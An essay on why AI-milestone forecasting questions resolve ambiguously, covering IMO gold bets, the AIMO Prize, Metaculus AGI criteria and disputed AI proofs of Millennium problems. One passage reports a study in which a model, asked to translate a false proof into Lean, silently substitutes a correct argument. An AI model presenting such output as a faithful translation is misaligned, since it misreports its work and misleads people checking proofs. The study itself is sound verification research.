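OpenAI's July result made these differences irrelevant, and the market resolved yes with Christiano's confirmation, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and this forecast did much better because neither company's model solved Problem 6. For the same contests, his Brier score was 0.85 on gold and 0.002 on the hardest problem.

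### Why some copies of the market show "N/A"

Some stored copies of the market on the bet show it resolved "N/A" on 9 December. The year must be 2024, because traders commenting in 2025 on one of these copies on Manifold were still arguing about a contest that hadn't happened yet.

Manifold ran some questions in two versions, one with play money and one, called sweepstakes, with winnings that people could withdraw as cash. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, a question's creator resolved the play-money version and the company resolved the sweepstakes version. The sweepstakes version of the olympiad market closed, while the play-money version stayed open. When a trader asked about the closure, the company replied that the criteria were "not really good enough" and that it had added the sweepstakes version in haste. The "N/A" almost certainly belongs to the sweepstakes version.

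### Conditions that closed models couldn't meet

The Grand Challenge required the AI to be released early so that outsiders could be sure it hadn't seen the problems. It also required each proof to be one that Lean could check within ten minutes, about as long as a human marker needs.

But the challenge was dormant by the time a model reached gold. Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, recalls that Daniel Selsam drew up rules and a committee but that the project "never went anywhere". In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained that Selsam lost interest because he became convinced that informal proofs were the way forward. The 2025 gold results supported that view, but a model that wrote informal proofs couldn't meet the challenge's rules.

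The trading firm XTX Markets actively runs the AIMO Prize, whose $5 million Grand Prize goes to the first model that performs at gold standard in a competition the organisers have approved. Winners must also follow the prize's rules on public sharing, so a company that scores 35 on the real olympiad with a private model can't claim it. On Manifold's market *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won*, the probability of a win before 2026 was at one point 52%.

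The organisers have also run contests for smaller progress prizes, with numerical answers instead of proofs. In the third contest, a team needed 47 correct answers out of 50 to win about $1.6 million, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) put the total awarded that year at over $2.5 million, which suggests nobody had yet won the $5 million. In June 2026, the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest much closer to the olympiad, with six olympiad-style problems and proofs graded by experts. Only models from three fully open families can enter.

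Polymarket's 2025 question was whether any AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. However, its rules named as sources for the answer the Grand Challenge, which was inactive, and the AIMO Prize, which excluded private models. In the last recorded trades, a share that would have paid a dollar if the answer was yes cost a tenth of a cent. In September 2025, two months after the gold results, Polymarket also listed an AI gold at the IMO among events that might still happen that year.

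The requirements of the open-source question on Metaculus were clearer. A month after the gold results, the estimate was 15 August 2026, and by November it was 28 August 2026. Forecasters evidently understood that the July results didn't count. Both dates fall soon after the 2026 contest, so the typical forecaster expected an open model to succeed at about the next opportunity.

An open-source model may have reached gold level. In Cline's test on the 2026 problems, a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, did so. Cline checked that no model had used a browser, but it was testing its own harness and used AI graders. A resolver would have to decide whether such a test is good enough, and whether a model is open source if its developer publishes the weights but not the training data.

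Xiaohongshu's claimed perfect score raises a different problem, because the company promised to release its model after the contest. If it does, the achievement could date from the contest or from the release, and that choice affects every forecaster's score on a question about when something will happen.

### What counts as public?

The Manifold market on publicly accessible AI resolved to "no" ten days after OpenAI's announcement. Its creator, Lovre, relied on MathArena's tests, in which no public model came close to gold. A trader objected that researchers had since reported gold-level results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest, and that others might soon find good prompts for older models.

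Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled a solution 20 times. Lovre joked that this method would solve all six problems if the researchers pasted the solutions into the prompt and asked the model to repeat them. People who know the answers can also steer a model without meaning to.

Lovre then proposed a fair test. If someone found a prompting method that reached gold on the 2025 paper, and the same method reached gold or nearly gold on the 2026 paper with the same models, Lovre would admit the mistake and everyone who had bet on yes would receive twice what they would have won. The new paper would show whether the method worked without knowledge of the answers.

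On a similar Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, the median date in March 2025 was 21 November 2025. By that November, the median had moved to 24 July 2026. AI models had reached gold for the first time in between, but they weren't public, and the next olympiad was eight months away.

### Informatics gold in February

In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus forecasters the equivalent question about the International Olympiad in Informatics. It resolved as of 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the community's median forecast of 28 November 2025.

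No informatics olympiad takes place in February, so the resolver probably accepted a test on problems from an earlier contest. In the argument over o3-mini, AdamK had cited a Metaculus question on the 2025 informatics olympiad whose rules allowed such a test. Christiano refused to allow it for mathematics. Two forecasters with identical views of AI progress could therefore have given quite different dates for the two olympiads because the rules differed.

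The crowd's apparent error also depends on this choice. If the question had required an AI to take a new olympiad paper, it couldn't have resolved before the summer of 2025. The median forecast would then have been at most a few months too late, and possibly too early.

### How the rules change a price

Traders have to estimate how a resolver will behave as well as what AI will achieve. Let E be the achievement, s the chance that the resolver accepts a real achievement, and f the chance of a yes when there was no real achievement. Then

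chance of a yes resolution = P(E) × s + (1 − P(E)) × f

Suppose gold has a 60% chance, the resolver would accept a real gold 80% of the time, and a false yes has a 10% chance if no AI reaches gold. The fair price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Someone who took that price as the probability of gold would be eight percentage points too low. A reader who knows s and f can recover the right figure:

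P(E) = (price − f) / (s − f) = (0.52 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.60

With these values, the fair price always lies between 10% and 80%, even if everyone is certain of gold.

The result is very sensitive to f. The trader pietrokc was wary of the market on the bet because it ran until the end of 2025. Pietrokc expected that models would have trained on the solutions by then, and that a company might claim its model hadn't. If that happened, pietrokc was at most 20% sure that Christiano and Yudkowsky would both say no, which would make f at least 80%.

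Before the contest, the market's price had reached 85%. The chance of gold this implied depended on f, the chance that the market would resolve yes without a real gold. Assuming a real gold was certain to count, the price implied a 25% chance of gold if f was 80%, and an 83% chance if f was 10%. Two people could therefore agree that the shares were fairly priced while their estimates of the chance of gold differed by 58 percentage points.

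Christiano's ruling and his later rules made the market less likely to resolve yes wrongly, which should have lowered the price even without any news about AI. A copy of the market that includes the full rules shows 45%. AI news probably contributed too. That spring, traders were discussing a paper in which leading language models scored below 5% on proofs from the US olympiad.

Once an achievement is public and nobody doubts it, P(E) is close to 1 and the price is close to s. The market on the bet rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, so traders saw roughly a 7% chance that the result wouldn't count or wouldn't hold up. Polymarket's final prices for 2025 implied an s of about 0.1%.

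Polymarket reused the same criteria for 2026, and in June that year a yes share traded at 82 cents. Unless traders thought a false yes was more than 82% likely, they must have put s at 82% or higher. They may have expected someone to win the AIMO Prize, or Polymarket to interpret its rules more loosely. Only 99 people had traded, so the price may not be very informative.

Comparing two markets can also show how likely traders thought it was that a real gold would count under a market's rules. Before the 2025 contest, a trader noticed that real-money markets put gold at 30%, while Manifold's market on reported gold was at 70%. Another trader guessed that the real-money markets required open-source AI. If both prices reflected a 70% chance of gold and only the real-money rules were restrictive, traders gave a real gold a 43% chance (0.30 / 0.70) of counting under those rules. But the gap could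 also come from differences between the traders on each site. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* notes that Manifold tends to be less accurate than real-money sites on the same questions.

These differences also affect forecasters' track records. Someone who gave AI a 90% chance of winning gold in early 2025, and entered that number on every market, would have a Brier score of 0.01 on the bet's market and 0.81 on the market about public AI.

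### Writing a better question

Question writers could have prevented most of these disputes with a few more sentences.

| What went wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One deadline covered building, testing and reporting | "Before the IMO" or "by the end of 2025" in the bet | Name the exam paper, the last date for changing the AI and the last date for reporting |
| Nobody knew how long a system could work | AlphaProof's three days in 2024 | State the total time for each paper, including failed problems |
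| People could help the model after seeing the problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro with hints | Fix the tools, instructions and number of attempts before the contest |
| The medal cut-off didn't fit the scoring | 28 points without partial credit in 2026 | State whether partial credit counts |
| Only the company had graded the proofs | OpenAI's first two days | Say whose grading counts and how long to wait for it |
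| The named source was inactive | The Grand Challenge on Polymarket | Name a second source |
| A release condition decided the answer | Polymarket and the AIMO Prize | Ask about ability and release separately |

Manifold's market on reported gold already included several of these repairs. Its rules specified the 2025 paper, set human time limits, banned internet access and required a report within a month. That deadline was meant to give companies time to publish while limiting the risk that a model would train on the solutions. Traders argued about the lack of a limit on the number of attempts. One expected attempts at ordinary proofs to be limited in practice, because nobody would grade ten versions of each.

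No list of resolution rules covers every case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power, which also counted being unable to fulfil his duties. Getting stuck in an elevator and missing a meeting might have met that condition. A named referee can deal with such cases. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that used the Metaculus terms without the open-source condition and named someone to decide if the two bettors disagreed.

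Christiano had another solution for borderline proofs. If nobody could tell whether the proofs would have earned gold, he would resolve the question to his own probability that they would have. If that probability were 70%, each yes share would pay 70% of its full value, so a small doubt about one proof wouldn't cost either side everything.

The release condition needs its own question because it depends on business decisions as well as ability. One trader thought a company might keep a gold-level AI secret for longer if people saw it as a close precursor to much more powerful systems. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gave a 60% chance that an AI would reach gold that year, and a 20% chance that its developer would release it before the contest if it was good enough. The combined chance is 12%. If companies then became more secretive and the second figure fell to 10%, the combined chance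 would fall to 6%, even though the forecaster's estimate of AI's ability hadn't changed. With separate questions, the July result would have resolved the ability question as yes and the release question as no.

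## Forecasts tied to loosely defined achievements

A forecasting question about olympiad gold can use the contest's own exam, marking scheme and medal cut-off. No such exam exists for general intelligence, or for the ability to draw whatever a person describes, so whoever writes the question has to design a test or rely on someone else's announcement. Both approaches have caused problems.

### A test that nobody runs

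One of the best-known AI questions on Metaculus is about when the first "weakly general" AI will exist, defined as a single software system that can do four things.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as human in conversation, to the standard of the Loebner silver prize | Disputed; the Loebner contest last ran in 2019 |
| Winograd schemas | Work out what pronouns refer to when grammar alone can't settle it, with a score of at least 90% | Many people consider it met |
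| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on a US college admission exam, from images of the pages | Many people consider it met |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Few developers now attempt it |

In August 2025, the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026, it was August 2028. AI systems had improved a great deal in those 11 months, yet the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25.

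Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI. But they may also have been forecasting how long it would take someone to run the whole test. Suppose a forecaster believes that existing systems could already meet all four criteria, and that there is a 28% chance each year that someone will demonstrate it. The chance that nobody has done so after 25 months is

(1 − 0.28)^(25/12) ≈ 0.50

This forecaster's median is also August 2028. Another forecaster might give the same date because they expect AI to need two more years of progress. A reader can't tell from the published median which of these beliefs led to it.

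Even the criteria that many people consider met can be disputed. The SAT criterion requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Old exams are easy to find online, so few developers could show that a model meets this requirement, and a strict resolver could reject a perfect score for that reason.

The test may also be too easy. The criteria rule out four separate programs joined together, because the system must be able to, for example, explain its exam answers or report its progress in the game, but they don't rule out training one model on exactly these tasks. A developer who did that might resolve the question without building anything general. The question could also stay open after someone had built a far more general system, because nobody had tried that system on an Atari game.

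Another Metaculus question has a similar problem. It resolves when an AI could build a programming system that can write a deep-learning system for transcribing speech "from scratch", which could mean either assembling it from standard data and published designs or inventing a design. Some commenters think this has already happened, because a coding model can assemble such a system. But the question's background is about AI that designs better versions of itself, which would require inventing a design.

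A question writer can avoid the first problem by finding an organisation that has agreed to run the test by a certain date, or by choosing a test that developers run anyway. ARC-AGI-3 would work if the question also specifies the harness.

### Pictures that were nearly right

In June 2022, image generators could draw a raven and a key but often failed to put the key in the raven's mouth. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 that generators would handle this kind of composition by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts describing odd scenes, with ten images per prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image with every detail right.

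These terms are easier to meet than they sound. Suppose a generator gets a scene right only one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The chance of succeeding on at least three of five prompts is then 77%. A generator that failed nine times out of ten would probably have won the bet, although few people would say it had mastered composition. In practice a generator tends to repeat its mistakes on a given prompt, so the true chance would be lower.

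Alexander claimed victory that September with images from Google's Imagen. Imagen wouldn't draw people for the test, so the images showed robots instead. Readers objected to the substitution and disagreed about whether some details were right, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he claimed victory again with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The 2022 dispute mattered little to the bet, because generators improved past the borderline cases before the deadline. A resolver who waited until June 2025 wouldn't have needed to decide whether a robot can stand in for a person. If the two had bet on when a generator would pass, the choice between the claims would have changed the answer by more than two years. Loose wording is most harmful when a question resolves on the date of the first success, because the first success is likely to be marginal.

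The bettors could also have graded some sample images together at the start, including a few near misses. For the final images, they could have used several graders who didn't know which bettor each answer favoured.

### A company that rates itself

The AI Digest survey for 2025 relied on OpenAI's own ratings of the danger from its models. This gave the organisers a public record to check, but OpenAI wrote the definitions, tested the models and announced the results. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents' probabilities were too low partly because they thought the company had an incentive to underreport risks. OpenAI raised its rating in all three remaining categories, so this worry was a poor guide to what it would announce. The ratings may still have been inaccurate, because a company can also have reasons to announce a high rating, such as caution or a wish to make its product look powerful.

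The definitions also caused problems. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model "high" risk in the category that covers chemical and biological weapons if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a threat. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters argued that new kinds of threat would be hard for a model to develop, and they seem to have been right. But helping people with basic training was enough for a "high" rating, and the median forecast of 30% was too low.

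Forecasters can easily underestimate the chance of an achievement that is defined as meeting either of two conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives the harder condition a 10% chance and the easier one 50%. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, so a forecaster who concentrates on the harder condition will give far too low an estimate.

OpenAI also removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025, so the survey organisers had to void that question. The median forecast had been 40% for a rise from medium to high. On the other three questions, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.26. With the fourth, it would have been

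rating rises: (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.28

rating stays: (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.23

The crowd would have scored better than a constant 50% forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.25, if the rating had stayed at medium, and clearly worse if it had risen. But the company changed its internal policy, which left the question without the answer needed to compare the two.

The organisers could have kept the question answerable by tying it to the 2023 text. If OpenAI later dropped a category, a named outside evaluator would judge whether any of its models met the old definition. But OpenAI would have to give the evaluator enough access to test the models. A simpler option is to ask two separate questions, one about what the company will announce and one about what independent tests will show.

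### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. These are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called the announcement a misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil deleted his post.

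Finding a forgotten proof is a different achievement from producing one, though it is useful and can be hard when the paper uses different terms from the problem. A forecasting question that resolved yes when an AI solved a problem "listed as open" would have counted GPT-5's searches as solutions.

A list of open problems doesn't need many errors for this to matter. Suppose a site lists 600 problems as open, and 5% of them, or 30, already have a published solution that the site's owner has missed. An AI model finds half of these. It also solves 0.5% of the 570 problems that really are open. It will then report about 18 solutions, of which only three are new:

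existing solutions found: 30 × 0.5 = 15

new solutions: 570 × 0.005 ≈ 3

The model in this example is about 100 times as likely to "solve" a problem that someone else has already solved as one that nobody has. Early successes on such a list are therefore weak evidence of original work until someone has searched the literature for existing solutions.

A question writer could require two specialists to confirm that they know of no earlier proof, and then wait three months before resolving the question so that other mathematicians have time to point one out. The delay would tie up traders' money.

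### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. A real fluid can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid properly.

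In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official wording, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, is far more careful than that of most forecasting questions. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one would be enough. Under statements A and B, the fluid's motion always stays smooth, while under C and D the smoothness can break down, and an outside force, such as stirring, may act on the fluid.

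On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that smooth solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down, both in unbounded space and in a periodic setting (statements C and D of the official prize problem). In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A spinning vortex then shrinks and stretches while it speeds up without limit, although the total energy stays finite. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, using an unreleased OpenAI model, and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

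Specialists had written the problem's wording, and it had been public for 26 years, but many of their colleagues had still thought of the problem without an outside force. Scientific American described the problem "as written" as solved, but reported that some mathematicians might see the result as a loophole. The construction depends on the force, so it isn't clear that anyone could extend it to a fluid without one.

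On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they have not yet released a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step. If their proof holds, the loophole will matter much less to mathematicians, but it will still matter to anyone who forecast a date, because the two claims are more than two months apart.

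### What the Lean version proves

A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem is good evidence for the theorem, but much weaker evidence for a paper published alongside the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated the difference with a simple example. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The false proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked Astra to translate this argument into Lean, but Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

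Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has. The closest Lean version is weaker because it needs five, and its proof uses a different calculation. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. So the Lean code can't verify the paper's own argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the argument is wrong, and they accept that the code proves the theorem.

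Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports the latest expert verdict on the September proof. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. On present evidence, a question about whether an AI has proved the theorem should therefore probably resolve yes, but one about whether OpenAI's paper is correct should stay open until specialists have checked it line by line.

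### Who gets the credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations with help from several AI models. They built on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which uses an outside force to produce a blowup. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. He alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted the same method for Navier–Stokes.

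OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said OpenAI's model had solved a version of the Euler problem with a totally different method, though its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI acknowledged that it began the project after hearing rumours, one of which turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it recognised their priority on the Euler problem with an outside force.

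The pair had also kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that nobody had looked at their data, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". Outsiders can't verify either statement, because only OpenAI has the records.

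The dispute affects any forecast about AI working *alone*, but not whether the theorem is true. By OpenAI's account, its staff gave different groups of agents different statements of the problem, moved agents from other problems to this one, told them about the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. None of this is a step in the proof, but a supervisor who gave a doctoral student this much help would expect to be acknowledged. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

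### How forecasters had worded the question

Forecasters had asked about AI and the Millennium problems for years. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. Only 14 people had made forecasts by early 2025, when the median date was December 2033. Their forecasts implied a 39% chance of a qualifying proof before 2030.

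Manifold markets used different criteria for whether AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* doesn't require official recognition by Clay. In another market, a trader asked what would happen if an AI played a major role but a human received the prize, and was told that a human couldn't provide any part of the solution. The background text of *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* refers to a single AI system and a formally accepted proof. Traders in that market put the chance at 31% in July 2025. *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* required only help from AI, and by October 2025 traders gave Navier–Stokes a 4% chance.

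The table applies these conditions to OpenAI's September proof.

| Question | Condition that matters most | Would the September proof count? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, independent AI | Independent work and a peer-reviewed journal | Not until a journal publishes it, and independence is open to dispute |
| Manifold, before 2032 | No need for Clay's recognition | Probably, if the version with an outside force is enough |
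| Manifold, AI by itself | No human part in the solution | Depends on whether directing the agents is part of the solution |
| Manifold, before 2030 | A single system and a formally accepted proof | Depends on who must accept it, and whether 10,000 agents are one system |
| Manifold, in 2025 | Help from AI by the end of 2025 | No, it came eight months too late |

Waiting for a decision from the Clay Mathematics Institute would remove most of the resolvers' discretion but could take many years. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), only Clay can award a prize or interpret the rules. Clay doesn't accept direct submissions, and it will consider a solution only if a qualifying outlet published it at least two years earlier and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Even if such an outlet had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, Clay couldn't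 have considered it before September 2028. The Poincaré conjecture was the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. Grigori Perelman had published his proof by 2003, and Clay awarded the prize in 2010.

On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. A prediction market that required an AI company to receive a prize could therefore resolve to "no" even if every mathematician accepted the proof.

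News reports are faster, but their headlines are not a reliable way to judge whether a milestone has been met. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement. The article was more cautious than its title and made the result's importance conditional on further scrutiny.

Later claims tested the wording in other ways. In October, OpenAI said that a model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. A market that relied on company announcements would have to count the proof even though almost nobody had seen it.

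On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had chosen the approach, and Anthropic's Claude had supplied key steps. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, and admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the argument. The result would satisfy a forecasting question that asked only whether AI had helped with a proof, but not one that excluded any human contribution.

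Reports differ on who had checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in the code. One Hindustan Times report says the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Another, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, covers events up to 24 November and says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. The first report is probably right, because it quotes a dated certificate from named organisations. But someone resolving a forecast who had read only the second would have had good reason to wait.

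### Who settles a dispute

When people disagree about a result, who settles the dispute depends on the platform. Metaculus staff can step in, and Kalshi, a prediction-market company, settles disputes itself. On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually resolves it. Private bettors can name a referee. Polymarket sends disputes to an outside service called UMA, where holders of a digital token vote and those with more tokens get more votes.

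The Wall Street Journal examined this system in 2026 using Polymarket data and public blockchain records. It linked at least 60% of the UMA voters active over the previous year directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest holders had more than half of the votes in most disputes. Nothing prevents people from voting on their own bets, and most voters are anonymous.

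UMA fines people who vote with the minority. UMA says the fine pushes voters towards the correct answer, and it may do so if voters expect each other to vote honestly. But the fine rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Someone who thinks the correct answer is no, but expects most votes to go to yes, can expect to lose less by voting yes.

The fine may also be too small to deter a voter who has bet on the outcome. Suppose a voter stands to gain $20,000 if the answer is yes, and the fine for being in the minority is $200. The voter believes that no is correct and that there is a 60% chance the majority will choose it. Voting yes then raises the expected fine by $40, from $80 to $120. But if the vote raises the chance of a yes by one percentage point, it adds $200 to the voter's expected gain.

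One member of a voting committee told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that people without a stake spent at most five minutes on research, while bettors had a reason to look harder. Bettors probably know the rules better, but they have just as strong a reason to find arguments for the side they bet on, so the extra research doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

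A spokeswoman for Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. The foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost money. The Journal's figures show conflicts of interest, but they don't by themselves show that any vote was wrong. However, 0.2% is an average over all contracts, most of which have obvious answers. The rate would probably be much higher for questions such as whether an AI has "solved" a famous problem. More than 1,150 bets had already led to disputes by the time of the Journal's report, more than in all of 2025.

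Platform staff also have conflicts of interest, since a controversial decision can drive customers away, but traders at least know whom to blame. Polymarket's staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company settled with a US regulator and handed them to UMA. The change supported Polymarket's argument that US rules didn't apply to it. The company still overrules UMA on rare occasions and often publishes clarifications while trading is open, so traders have to predict what UMA's token holders will decide and whether the company will intervene.

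### Strict wording or a judge

Strict wording lets people who distrust each other agree on the answer, and lets forecasters know the rules before they bet. It works well for an achievement that somebody measures routinely, such as a score on a particular exam, but badly over long periods, because the question writer has to guess which tests people will still care about. The Atari game in the Metaculus question was a serious research problem when the question opened, but developers today have little reason to attempt it.

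A judge can take account of events that the question's writer didn't foresee, such as robots taking the place of people or a forgotten paper that already contains the proof. But forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists is an extreme example. Someone who expects very capable AI by 2030 could still reasonably answer no, because Bostrom might prefer a different term or stay silent.

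Judges can become more predictable by ruling on hypothetical cases in advance. Before a question on the Millennium problems opens, a judge could publish rulings on ten of them, such as a proof that relies on outside help, a proof in Lean that nobody understands, and a proof for which a human chose the method. Forecasters could then use these rulings to predict how the judge would decide a real case. The judge shouldn't trade on the question, and should have a named deputy in case they lose interest, as happened with the IMO Grand Challenge.

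A question writer can use both methods by posting two questions with the same deadline. One would resolve strictly by a fixed test, and the other by a named judge who decides whether the achievement has happened in the ordinary sense. For weakly general AI, the first question would keep the four criteria. For the second, the judge would decide whether a single system could handle most intellectual tasks that a typical college-educated person can do, and would publish the reasons.

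The difference between the forecasts is useful in itself. Suppose forecasters give the letter version a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and the judge's version 70%. Then there must be at least a 40% chance that the judge says yes while the letter version stays at no:

P(judge yes, letter no) ≥ 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

A reader would learn that forecasters expect the fixed test to miss the achievement, which the 30% alone would not show. If the median for the Metaculus question had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the median for a version resolved by a judge stayed the same or moved earlier, that would have been good evidence that forecasters had lost confidence in the test rather than in AI.

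Equal forecasts wouldn't show that the two versions measure the same thing. Both could stand at 50% although people expect them to resolve differently every time. A third question, on whether the two answers will differ, fills this gap. If its probability is d, then

P(judge yes, letter no) = (d + P(judge yes) − P(letter yes)) / 2

With d at 50% and the figures above, there is a 45% chance that only the judge says yes and a 5% chance that only the letter version resolves yes. The 5% covers cases such as a model trained specifically for the four tasks. Forecasters would therefore be more worried that the test will miss a general AI than that a narrow AI will pass it.

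Three questions take more effort than one, and on a small site they would split a limited number of traders. The prices could then differ for reasons unrelated to AI. A survey or tournament can avoid this by asking the same people all three questions.

A pair of questions would also have separated the two disagreements over Navier–Stokes. The letter version could require a Lean proof of any of Clay's four statements, with independent experts confirming that the code formalizes the problem correctly. For the other version, three specialists in fluid equations could judge whether the central question was settled. OpenAI's proof would probably have satisfied the letter version within weeks. The specialists might have waited for a proof without an outside force, and forecasters who expected this would have received credit.
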